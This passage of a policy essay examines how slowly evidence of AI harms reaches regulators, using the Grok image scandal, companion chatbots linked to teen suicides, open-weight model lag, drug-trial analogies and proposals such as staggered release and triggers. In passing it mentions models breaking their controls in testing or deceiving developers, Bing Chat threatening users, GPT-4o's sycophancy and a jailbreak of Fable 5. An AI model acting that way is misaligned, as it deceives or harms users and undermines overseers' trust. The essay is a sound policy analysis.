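| Kind of harm | Likeliest route to a public body | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden disaster | Mandatory incident report | Usually arrives after the damage |
| Model that breaks its controls in testing | Voluntary disclosure, embedded assessors | Often below the state thresholds |
| Dangerous ability in an unreleased model | Summaries of internal-use risk, assessors | The company writes the summary |
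| Fraud or hacking by people who use AI | Police, threat reports | Victims seldom know that AI was involved |
| Slow injury to individual users | Doctors, lawsuits, reports from users | Each case looks isolated |
| Harm from mass adoption | Records of courts, payrolls and schools | There is no incident to report |

The harms in the last two rows have the weakest routes to regulators. Even a good system for individual reports would do little for the young worker whose job a company never advertised. For these harms, a labour ministry or a court administrator with twenty years of records is more useful than an incident portal, but nobody has given those bodies the job of telling an AI regulator when the figures change.

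### Whether anybody can use the reports

In California, reports go to the emergency services office, and in Illinois they go to the emergency management agency. These agencies are used to urgent, sudden events, so they are suited to handling reports of a cyberattack or a stolen model. They are poorly suited to handling evidence of gradual harm, such as students forgetting algebra. A cybersecurity centre hosts California's portal, and its staff should be able to judge a report of a hack but may struggle to judge a claim that a model deceived its developers.

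New York has created a dedicated office inside its financial regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can make rules, so the people who read the incident reports will also be able to act on them. DWT describes the regulator's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. On paper, this is the strongest of the three states' arrangements, though the office has not yet received a mandatory report.

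Regulators need technical expertise as well as legal powers to question a developer's account. A reviewer has to ask which model was running, which logs survive, and whether a faulty test environment is a plausible explanation. Few people can do this, and the companies they would be checking can pay them far more than a state can. Illinois's reporting provisions set no minimum number of technical staff, though developers there pay a registration fee that could help pay for some staff.

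Illinois's agency must also use its annual report to recommend any changes the law needs. If officials see only the four kinds of incident, they will have little basis for recommending that the law add another kind.

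## How long evidence takes, compared with how fast AI changes

Evidence can reach the right regulators in good order and still be too late to use. The deadline depends on the decision the evidence was meant to inform, and iterative deployment has two deadlines.

If each release is supposed to prepare people for the next, stronger system, evidence from one release is much less useful once the next is out. The evidence is needed even before launch day, because a company shapes a model in training and then has its own staff work with it. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published its account of the model. If a company released a new model every four months, with six weeks of internal use before each launch, there would be about eleven weeks to gather evidence from one release before staff started using the next model.

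The reversal deadline is the point at which changing course becomes too hard. It depends on what people have built around the technology, so nobody can give it an exact date. A regulator who misses the release deadline may still meet this one. A rule based on a model that its developer has already replaced can still bind later models, as long as the public and the industry would accept the rule.

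### Counting the delay in generations

The whole delay, from a release to a rule that applies, is a sum:

delay = exposure + appearance of harm + detection + attribution + report + rule.

The first five parts add up to the evidence lag. Dividing the lag by the interval between releases gives the number of model generations that pass during it.

Suppose it takes three months for enough people to use a system, six for the harm to appear, two for somebody to notice it, three to trace it to AI, one to report it to the regulator and nine to make the rule. The regulator then gets its first evidence 15 months after release and finishes the rule at 24 months. If a new model comes out every four months, that is nearly four generations before the evidence arrives and six before the rule is made.

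In this invented example, a law requiring companies to report within a day would shorten the delay from 24 months to 23. For the whole 24-month delay to pass before the next model came out, developers would have to release only one model every two years.

Adding these times together slightly overstates the delay, because the stages can overlap. Legislators can draft a bill while researchers still argue about causes. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on whether the new model would do harm in the same way, which a count of model generations doesn't measure.

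### Sexualised images on X

The image generator in X's chatbot, Grok, is close to the best case for how quickly evidence can appear, because the harm was immediate and visible in public posts. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* dates the launch of the editing feature, which let users alter photographs of real people, to 29 December 2025.

| Date | Event | Days since launch |
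|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | The editing feature launches | 0 |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacts X | 7 |
| 9 January | X limits image generation to paying users | 11 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 14 |
| 14 January | X says Grok will stop editing real people into revealing clothing | 16 |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens its own investigation | 28 |
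| 7 May | EU negotiators agree to ban "nudification" systems | 129 |
| 27 July | The law containing the ban enters into force | 210 |
| 2 December | The ban starts to apply | 338 |

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that many complaints had come in by 3 January. Two days later, AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 images that Grok had generated. It found that 53 percent of the images showed people in minimal attire and 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The researchers had finished collecting the images on 1 January, four days before publication.

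Estimates of the scale followed within the month. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the total at just over three million, but its figure included men and children and relied on a statistical model. Most of the harms in the earlier sections still have no estimate this good after several years.

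The evidence took about a week to reach a regulator, and the EU's rule took another eleven months. If a new generation of AI models arrives every four months, the whole process lasted nearly three generations.

Even eleven months was quick, partly because of luck. The Commission had proposed a bill to simplify the EU's AI rules in November 2025, before the scandal. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* describes the ban as an addition to that bill made in the wake of the Grok affair. Without that bill, the ban would presumably have taken longer.

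Enforcing the older laws has been slower still. Ofcom (2026) could demand an explanation from X within a week because the Online Safety Act was already in force, but the act requires it to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's response before making a final decision. Nine months later, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), the investigation had just reached the phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had broken the law. The same article cites findings that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented.

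In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, gave MPs two reasons for Ofcom's pace. The regulator needs a written code before it can measure a company against one, and it had spent a year and a half writing codes. It also did not know what Grok had done until it investigated. Anyone could see the pictures, but X and its sister company xAI had the information that explained them.

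The Commission's case about Grok was also undecided in early December. An earlier case under the same law, the Digital Services Act, gives a sense of how long it might last. The Commission opened that case, against Meta, in April 2024, and *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced the first findings about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years later. At that speed, preliminary findings about Grok would arrive in the second half of 2028.

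The Digital Services Act was supposed to spare regulators some of the wait for evidence by requiring the largest platforms to assess risks before anyone is hurt. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

Missing the release deadline did less damage here than one would expect from the number of model generations. The EU banned a kind of output, whichever model produces it, so the ban will still apply to the next version of Grok. X had also restricted the feature within 16 days, long before any regulator ruled. But for the people in the pictures, the reversal deadline passed as soon as other users saved copies.

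### Companion chatbots and young users

A California law on companion chatbots came more than three years after they launched, and for two of those years the public knew of no lawsuit over a death.

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. According to a complaint that Megan Garcia filed in a federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024, her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, started using the service in April 2023 and died by suicide on 28 February 2024.

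Officials then moved fairly quickly. The Texas attorney general began investigating Character.AI that December. California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, on 30 January 2025. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure their chatbots' effects on children. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, the law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks.

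| Part of the delay | Grok images | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | None to speak of | 7 months |
| Appearance of harm | Hours or days | 10.5 months |
| Detection, attribution and report | About a week | 8 months |
| Rule | 11 months | 14 months |
| Total | 11 months | 39.5 months |
| Generations, at one every four months | Nearly 3 | Nearly 10 |

Rule-making was the longest single part in both cases, but for companion chatbots the earlier parts together took 25 months. Even if California had passed its law the day after Garcia sued, six generations of models would already have gone by.

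The actual release history roughly matches the estimate of ten generations. Over those 39 months, OpenAI alone went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, with GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 among the models in between.

One family's dates are only a rough guide to a whole category of product. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had also used Character.AI, died in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her parents sued in September 2025, so the public claim about the cause of her death came 22 months after it. A regulator who relies on lawsuits learns of cases in the order that families find out what happened and find a lawyer, which may differ from the order in which the harm occurred.

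The evidence that reached the legislature was also weak by scientific standards. A complaint is an allegation, and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether its chatbot caused the deaths. The legislature passed the law based on individual cases, when no one knew how common such harm was. From July 2027, four years and nine months (fourteen generations) after Character.AI's launch, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports will not count injuries.

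New York's law on companion chatbots, part of its 2025 budget, took effect in November 2025, two months before California's. Britain was slower. In February 2026, Ofcom set out the limits of the Online Safety Act on AI chatbots. By late November, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported that children were more likely than adults to use chatbots, that two-thirds of adults used them, and that both groups were turning to them for companionship.

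That figure matters for the reversal deadline because a strict age limit would have inconvenienced few British families in 2022 but would now take something away from most children. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, so a single company can still reverse course. Doing the same across every chatbot that children use for homework would be much harder.

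### How fast models, users and copies arrive

An assumed interval of four months between models is, if anything, too long. Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview in April 2026, released Fable 5 in June, and had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 by November. That is three steps in about seven months. At that rate, a 24-month delay would span about ten generations. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra and still released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Some of these steps were small, and a regulator can probably ignore a few of them. Anthropic has since paused general release of new frontier models and delayed training the next ones by at least six weeks. This gives regulators more time before the next release, but six weeks is only about a seventeenth of two years.

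AI products can gain users even faster than companies release new models. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. On 21 October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That averages more than 220,000 a day. At that rate, a product would gain about 1.5 million users in the week it took Ofcom to contact X about Grok.

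Many of those 10 million people may have lost interest after setting up an account, so the figure doesn't show how many depend on Muse. The reversal deadline comes later, once people have handed over tasks they no longer want to do themselves. Still, a regulator had only days to study Muse while few people used it, whereas some colleges had waited a year or more to get Facebook.

Open-weight models set a harder time limit, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best one, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months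 behind on cyber* (2026).

| Delay from release to rule | Lead of open-weight models over the rule, overall | The same lead in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months, as with Grok | 8 months | 4 to 5 months |
| 24 months | 21 months | 17 to 18 months |
| 39.5 months, as with companion chatbots | 36.5 months | 32.5 to 33.5 months |

If a closed model's release reveals a dangerous ability, then on these figures people will be able to download a comparable model well before a rule applies, even if the rule comes as fast as the EU's ban did. A developer can add safeguards to its own service in the meantime, but that does nothing about the copies. (Benchmark averages are a loose guide to any one ability, and the gap could widen.)

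X could restrict Grok with one decision, but a rule is much harder to enforce when there are many suppliers, as the market for nudification tools shows. The day after the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. But the Commission evidently expected trouble, because it had already asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to its announcement *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Its guidelines for applying the ban were still a draft, open for comment until January 2027.

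Governments can also lengthen the delay by postponing a rule they have already passed. The law that banned nudification systems postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, the category that includes AI used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the deadline for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The delay for stand-alone systems is 16 months, or four generations.

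The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says the postponement is meant to prevent legal uncertainty, and companies can hardly comply with duties that nobody has defined. But the evidence about hiring algorithms that reject the same applicant everywhere came from applications made between 2018 and 2022. The EU rules that could apply to such software will now take effect at least five years after the last of those applications.

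### Whether release itself uses up the time

Releasing AI systems may itself speed up AI development, which the discussion so far has not considered. If so, iterative deployment reduces the time regulators have to act on the evidence it produces.

A release can speed up AI development, most obviously by putting pressure on competitors. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google announced its chatbot Bard less than ten weeks later. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said people should know that Microsoft had made Google dance. A hurried competitor may also do less safety work. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Vergnolle argues that the company behind Grok chose to remove guardrails, or not to build them, for speed, an edgy image and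 a higher market value. This is an opinion about the company's motives, though the staffing figures are consistent with it.

Releasing a model can also speed up copying. Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so outsiders can't do it to a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic has caught people distilling Claude.

Users can also make it difficult to switch off an old model, which is about the simplest limit a developer can impose. OpenAI had to undo GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT after fifteen months of use. So many people objected that the company restored the model for paying customers within days, and it did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

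Companies that want to protect their user base also resist regulation. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom's head of legal and one other person were in court that week facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act.

How much a release shortens the time regulators have depends on what would have happened without it. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI finished releasing it, so holding a model back may gain only the few months until somebody else catches up. Altman argued in a 2023 essay that starting early would probably slow the whole transition, because developers would have less unused computing power to put into a sudden advance. That was a reasonable guess, but ChatGPT's success then attracted a great deal of money for building more computing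 power. On balance, release has probably shortened the time regulators have, though nobody can say by how much.

The better defence of release is political, since no rule passes without public attention and the public takes no notice without a release. Nudification tools are a fairly good example. They existed before Grok's editing feature, and Ofcom had already fined one such site for its weak age checks, but the EU added its ban only after millions of images had appeared on a major social network. By September 2026 Ofcom was warning companies that they had weeks left to put in place measures against intimate images and deepfakes. A quieter, more cautious launch might have left the problem on websites that most politicians had never heard of.

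However, public attention is a poor guide to which harms to regulate. The same European vote banned something everybody had seen and delayed the rules for hiring and credit, where rejected applicants don't see the harm. Slow, diffuse harms most need someone to push rules through early, but they are the least likely to cause a scandal.

AI risks can also draw attention without a public release. The Hugging Face hack came out of an internal test, and by September both OpenAI and Newsom were pressing for stronger rules in California. However, it took a break-in at another company to prompt this.

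## Ways to make staged release more informative, and the case for acting sooner

In The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, philosopher of science Moti Mizrahi argues that AI developers, like drug companies, should have to test their products on informed volunteers before general release. He wrote the piece after OpenAI's Sam Altman praised "gradual iterative deployment" at a 2023 conference. Mizrahi compares OpenAI to an imaginary company, XPharma, that admits its drug has safety problems and urges people to start taking it now, to get a feel for a world with more effective drugs. Nobody would take XPharma seriously, and real drug companies may not sell a drug to find out whether it is safe.

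### What drug trials can settle

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal data and a plan for the study. The agency has 30 days to review them and can block a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. FDA's *Step 3* describes how the trials then grow in stages.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
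|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for benefits and side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and look for rarer or slower side effects | 25 to 30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Continue to monitor safety | |

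On these figures, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. The sequence of phases resembles the trial-stage model of Guerreiro and colleagues, in which a regulator rather than the developer decides whether to continue.

Even so, much of the evidence about drugs comes from their use after they go on sale. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 trial participants suffers a side effect, it could still affect one patient in 1,000. The FDA accepts in *Step 5* that it cannot have complete safety information when it approves a drug. About a third of the new drugs it approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action, such as a new warning, according to research cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. The share was higher among cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. *Postmarket Safety Actions for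 Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of these 52 drugs needed such an action, typically about two years after approval.

Serious problems can take much longer. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, among withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first report of an adverse reaction and 10 years to the first withdrawal. A drug is the same chemical after ten years, so the late finding still protects patients. With a new AI model every four months, a finding that took ten years would concern a model 30 generations old.

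Mizrahi's objection is therefore about order. Drug companies also learn from sales, but only after a trial and an official decision. An AI Now Institute memo, *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation*, explains that this order matters because the FDA has the most power just before a product reaches the market, when the company badly wants permission, and considerably less afterwards. The memo also credits the FDA with making companies produce information, since they cannot sell their drugs without investigating and documenting them.

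Trial protocols would carry over to AI fairly easily. A protocol states in advance what researchers will measure, for how long, and whether there will be a control group. If OpenAI had been required to write one for its GPT-4o update, it would have had to decide before the small trial whether to measure sycophancy, a problem its staff were already discussing.

The usual objection to testing AI models like drugs is that a drug treats a particular condition, whereas people use one chatbot to draft wills, practise Spanish and talk about their marriages, and nobody can run a trial for every use. For a similar reason, the AI Now memo recommends FDA-style checks mainly for particular applications, since identifying every possible harm of a general-purpose model in advance may be intractable. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, adds that laboratory tests can miss unknown capabilities and cannot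 measure social consequences such as lost jobs. A drug trial would also miss these social consequences, because it compares individuals.

This is a good argument against requiring a trial of everything, but a poor reason not to test the uses a developer plainly intends. A company that builds an AI companion for teenagers knows how teenagers will use it, and could run a six-month trial before launch.

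### Conditions for an experiment on society

If some learning has to happen in public, there should be criteria for when that is acceptable. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of any technology with little operating experience as a social experiment, and adapts the ethics of medical research to it.

Informed consent doesn't adapt well to the introduction of a technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone the technology will affect, and if each of them had to agree, one person could veto something that benefits millions. The information a sensible person would want may also not exist yet. Van de Poel instead derives 16 conditions from four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just. Approval by a democratically legitimate body replaces individual consent.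 Other conditions, such as a right to withdraw, keep the majority from sacrificing a minority.

The table compares the conditions most relevant to AI with how developers released their systems up to late 2026.

| Condition | AI releases |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable ways of learning first | Developers test capabilities thoroughly, but seldom test for slow harms |
| Monitor effects and protect privacy | Developers monitor conversations, but see little of what happens afterwards |
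| Contain harm | Restricted release does this, and open-weight release gives it up |
| Scale up deliberately, to limit harm and to learn | The GPT-4o update reached all ChatGPT users in two days |
| Be able and willing to stop | OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days, but nobody can recall downloaded models |
| Get democratic approval | Legislatures set some duties, and companies decide on each release |
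| Let people withdraw | Users can close an account, but job applicants can't opt out of an employer's software |
| Protect vulnerable people | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s three years after launch |

Developers do best on stopping and worst on deliberate scaling and democratic approval. Their weakness on scaling matters most for evidence, because van de Poel favors gradual growth partly to improve learning.

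The US government showed in June 2026 that it can stop a model already in use, when it issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that in effect suspended access worldwide. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, reports that officials acted after another company found a jailbreak and alerted them, without any systematic finding that Fable was riskier than its rivals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the order was so complex to enforce that Anthropic had to shut the models down. The government later lifted the restrictions but did not explain what had made the model safe. Van de Poel asks for clear responsibility for stopping as well as the ability to stop, and in this case neither the company nor its customers could have known who would decide or on what grounds. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown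 in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Mollen notes that some philosophers think calling every new technology an experiment makes the word useless. They have a point about most AI launches, which have no comparison group and nobody outside the company to record the result. But governments have run real social experiments. Van de Poel mentions the American income maintenance experiments of 1968 to 1982, which used control groups where possible.

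### Staggered access

Facebook's college-by-college opening let economists measure a slow harm, but Facebook chose the order and began with selective colleges. Choosing the order by lottery would remove that weakness. Suppose a company wants to add long-term memory to its companion chatbot. It divides 40 regions at random into four groups and opens the feature to one group every six months. Some regions will lack the feature for the first 18 months. Because they were chosen at random, a large difference in loneliness between the groups with and without the feature is probably due to the feature.

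Staggering a release by region provides the comparison group that ChatGPT's launch lacked. However, people in the waiting regions go without the feature, which is a serious drawback if it would help them. They may also use a rival's version, which makes the effect harder to measure. If 70 percent of people in the open regions use the feature and 40 percent in the waiting regions use a rival's version, the difference in use is only 30 points. The measured effect is then three-tenths of what it would be if everyone in the open regions and no one in the waiting regions used such a feature. Because the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, the trial needs about 11 times as many people. Staggering therefore works best for a feature that no rival offers, unless a regulator puts every company on the same schedule. It also can't detect a harm that takes longer to appear than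 the last group's wait.

### Different shares of users in different places

Randomly choosing which regions get a product can show that it does harm, but to learn how the harm grows with adoption, researchers have to vary the share of people who get access. Suppose they randomly assign court districts to five levels of access to an AI tool for drafting lawsuits. The waiting times in this example are invented.

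| Share of residents with access | Average wait for everyone |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 months |
| 25% | 12.2 months |
| 50% | 12.8 months |
| 75% | 13.8 months |
| 100% | 15.2 months |

Comparing districts reveals the harm, which interference hides from any comparison within a district. It also shows that the harm grows unevenly. The first quarter of residents adds 0.2 months, and the last quarter adds 1.4.

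The design is expensive because it requires many towns, and the number of towns matters more than the number of people. Neighbours share employers, schools and news, so their outcomes are correlated. If that correlation is only 0.01, a town of 10,000 residents is as informative as about 99 independent people, by the same formula as for correlated forecasters. A comparison of 50 such towns, half with full use and half with none, could reliably detect an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly the size of Facebook's effect on students. If use differed by only 30 percentage points between the two groups, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.27 standard deviations.

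Some harms are also too widespread to measure by comparing towns. A town can have its own court queue, but junior programmers compete in a national job market.

### Long-term panels

A panel study follows the same people for years. A panel on AI should recruit some people before they start using a product, which would provide the baseline missing from the evidence on slow harms. It should also keep following people who quit, so that they aren't lost from the data, and record which model version each person used.

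Retaining panel members is expensive, and even a panel that kept 90 percent of them each year would have only 59 percent left after five years. If a harm affected one user in 1,000, a panel that began with 20,000 users would then contain about 12 cases, assuming that the people harmed were no more likely to drop out. Non-users will also become scarcer and less typical, so a panel can't prove by itself that AI caused a harm. It would be far more informative when combined with staggered access, which would randomize when people started.

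Results would come too late to affect the next release, but they could still arrive before the reversal deadline, especially for children, if someone started recruiting now.

### Required usage statistics

A law could require every large developer to report the same few numbers each quarter: users by age group, time spent, the share of traffic it doesn't retain, and the rate of specified problems in a random sample of conversations. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania suggests that companies can produce such rates. Random sampling also avoids the problem with counts of banned accounts, which include only the accounts a company caught.

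*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, February 2025) compared seven jurisdictions and found that only the EU fully required reports on how models are used and what effects they have after deployment. Such reports would reduce developers' control over the evidence. They would also require paid reviewers and sacrifice some of users' privacy. A company could improve its numbers by defining problems narrowly, so auditors would need to recheck part of the sampled data.

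The numbers would still cover only the conversations themselves, so a regulator would also need hospital, school or court records. Drug regulators do something similar. FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* explains that no particular number of reports establishes a new safety concern, and that the agency often needs several sources.

### Triggers agreed in advance

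Regulators could shorten rule-making by setting a trigger before the evidence arrives, specifying what to measure, what level requires action and what that action will be. For instance, if more than 2 percent of teenage users in random samples showed signs of dependence, the developer would have to switch off the companion features for that age group until outsiders had reviewed them. Companies already have triggers for dangerous capabilities, such as the Critical level that obliged OpenAI to strengthen Astra's safeguards. A trigger for harm would need an outside body to take the measurement.

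People who disagree about how likely a harm is can still agree on what to do if it appears, and agreeing will probably be easier before anyone knows which company will trigger that response. If the trigger also limited how widely a developer could release a product, it would come close to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

The main technical problem is false alarms. If a harmless product has a 5 percent chance each month of crossing the threshold by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm over two years is 71 percent. Requiring two bad months in a row reduces that to about 5 percent, but delays the response to a real harm by a month. Regulators can tolerate more false alarms if the first response imposes little burden, such as a compulsory inquiry.

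Triggers would have been of limited help with companion chatbots, because most of the delay came before rule-making began. Nobody was measuring the harm in 2022, so regulators had no measurement to tie a trigger to. Triggers are also vulnerable to political pressure, since a government that sets a threshold can raise it when an important company is about to cross it.

### How much evidence to require

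Most of these designs need a law, and passing one raises the same dispute about how much evidence is enough, even though the law's purpose would be to produce evidence.

Casper and colleagues argue that very little evidence should be needed to justify process regulation, which governs how developers work. They distinguish it from substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do. In the food industry, requiring a nutrition label is process regulation, while banning an ingredient is substantive. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. The 15 process rules they list include registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, monitoring reports and protection for whistleblowers.

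The best argument for acting sooner is that waiting doesn't bring the missing evidence. Microsoft never published an account of why its Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court. Industries have exploited the demand for proof, too. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

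The strongest reply is that process rules can be costly and still yield little. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible, which is plausible if companies only have to file a form, but less so for a requirement that every frontier model get an independent risk assessment. A disclosure law can also require the wrong information, as California's SB 53 does if the aim is to learn about everyday harm. A useless reporting duty may then last for decades, if Clark's ratchet holds.

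Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser dispute that last point in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review. They argue that waiting is itself a decision that shapes society, and that legislators can change a rule when they learn more. They admit that institutions prefer stability to revision. Still, institutions do sometimes revise their rules, as the EU did when it postponed those for high-risk systems before they had taken effect.

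A second position is that costly rules need more evidence. In a 2024 article quoted by Casper and colleagues, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They wanted research on marginal risk, meaning the harm AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. This helps prevent costly rules that address the wrong risks. They also called for model registration, incident reporting and monitoring, and for a blueprint, similar to a set of triggers, that matches policy responses to different conditions. Supporters of this approach also want legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards.

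Casper and colleagues reply that these goals are too vague to act on, and that five of the article's seventeen authors had industry ties it did not disclose. The ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it. A stronger objection is that some evidence of marginal risk exists only in developers' logs, and that when a harm is irreversible, the high standard may be met only after the harm is done. The two groups differ less than their rhetoric suggests, since both want governments to collect evidence now and they disagree mainly about who should bear the risk in the meantime.

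Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust the forecasts behind early restrictions. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, they call estimates of the probability of AGI risk "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate them. They favour resilience, meaning defences that limit damage whatever its source, and expect AI to spread slowly enough to leave time to build them. For example, a bank that verifies large transfers by a second route is safer whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and it can justify the expense without a forecast. Ransomware's ten-year rise and AI's small effect on total employment so far fit their view.

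But slow adoption by institutions doesn't slow down individuals such as Grok's users, and an attacker can use AI against a hospital that hasn't adopted it. Slow diffusion also delays evidence of harms that depend on mass adoption, so regulators may not learn more from the extra time it gives them.

Some proposals would require approval before a model is released at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew lessons from the FDA for general-purpose models. By 2026 the idea had reached the White House, where Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of requiring that advanced systems be "proven safe", a position the White House later seemed to soften, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory evaluation gates before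 deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A Senate draft would go further by letting the federal government block unsafe models, and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The best argument for approval concerns threshold harms, which a record of safe use cannot reveal in advance. A test that models must pass before release can stop a dangerous one before the public has it. Sexton adds that the government already blocks models when it chooses, as Fable's suspension showed, so the choice is whether it follows a published procedure or improvises.

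Opponents reply that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, and that a vague standard invites abuse. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that an approval agency would probably punish companies the government dislikes, a particular danger for products that generate speech. Sexton concedes the risk of White House interference and considers licensed private auditors instead, but the developers would pay them, so they might approve models too easily. A narrower approval requirement would avoid part of the objection. Officials could publish a standard for hacking or biological weapons and leave everything else to monitoring, though the requirement would then do nothing about loneliness or lost skills.

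Even a narrow pre-release check needs staff. Sexton puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, at $15 million and says it needs at least $100 million a year. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours seriously considering an approval requirement, lists several preparations governments should pursue before applying one to frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory but give the agency no power to block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.
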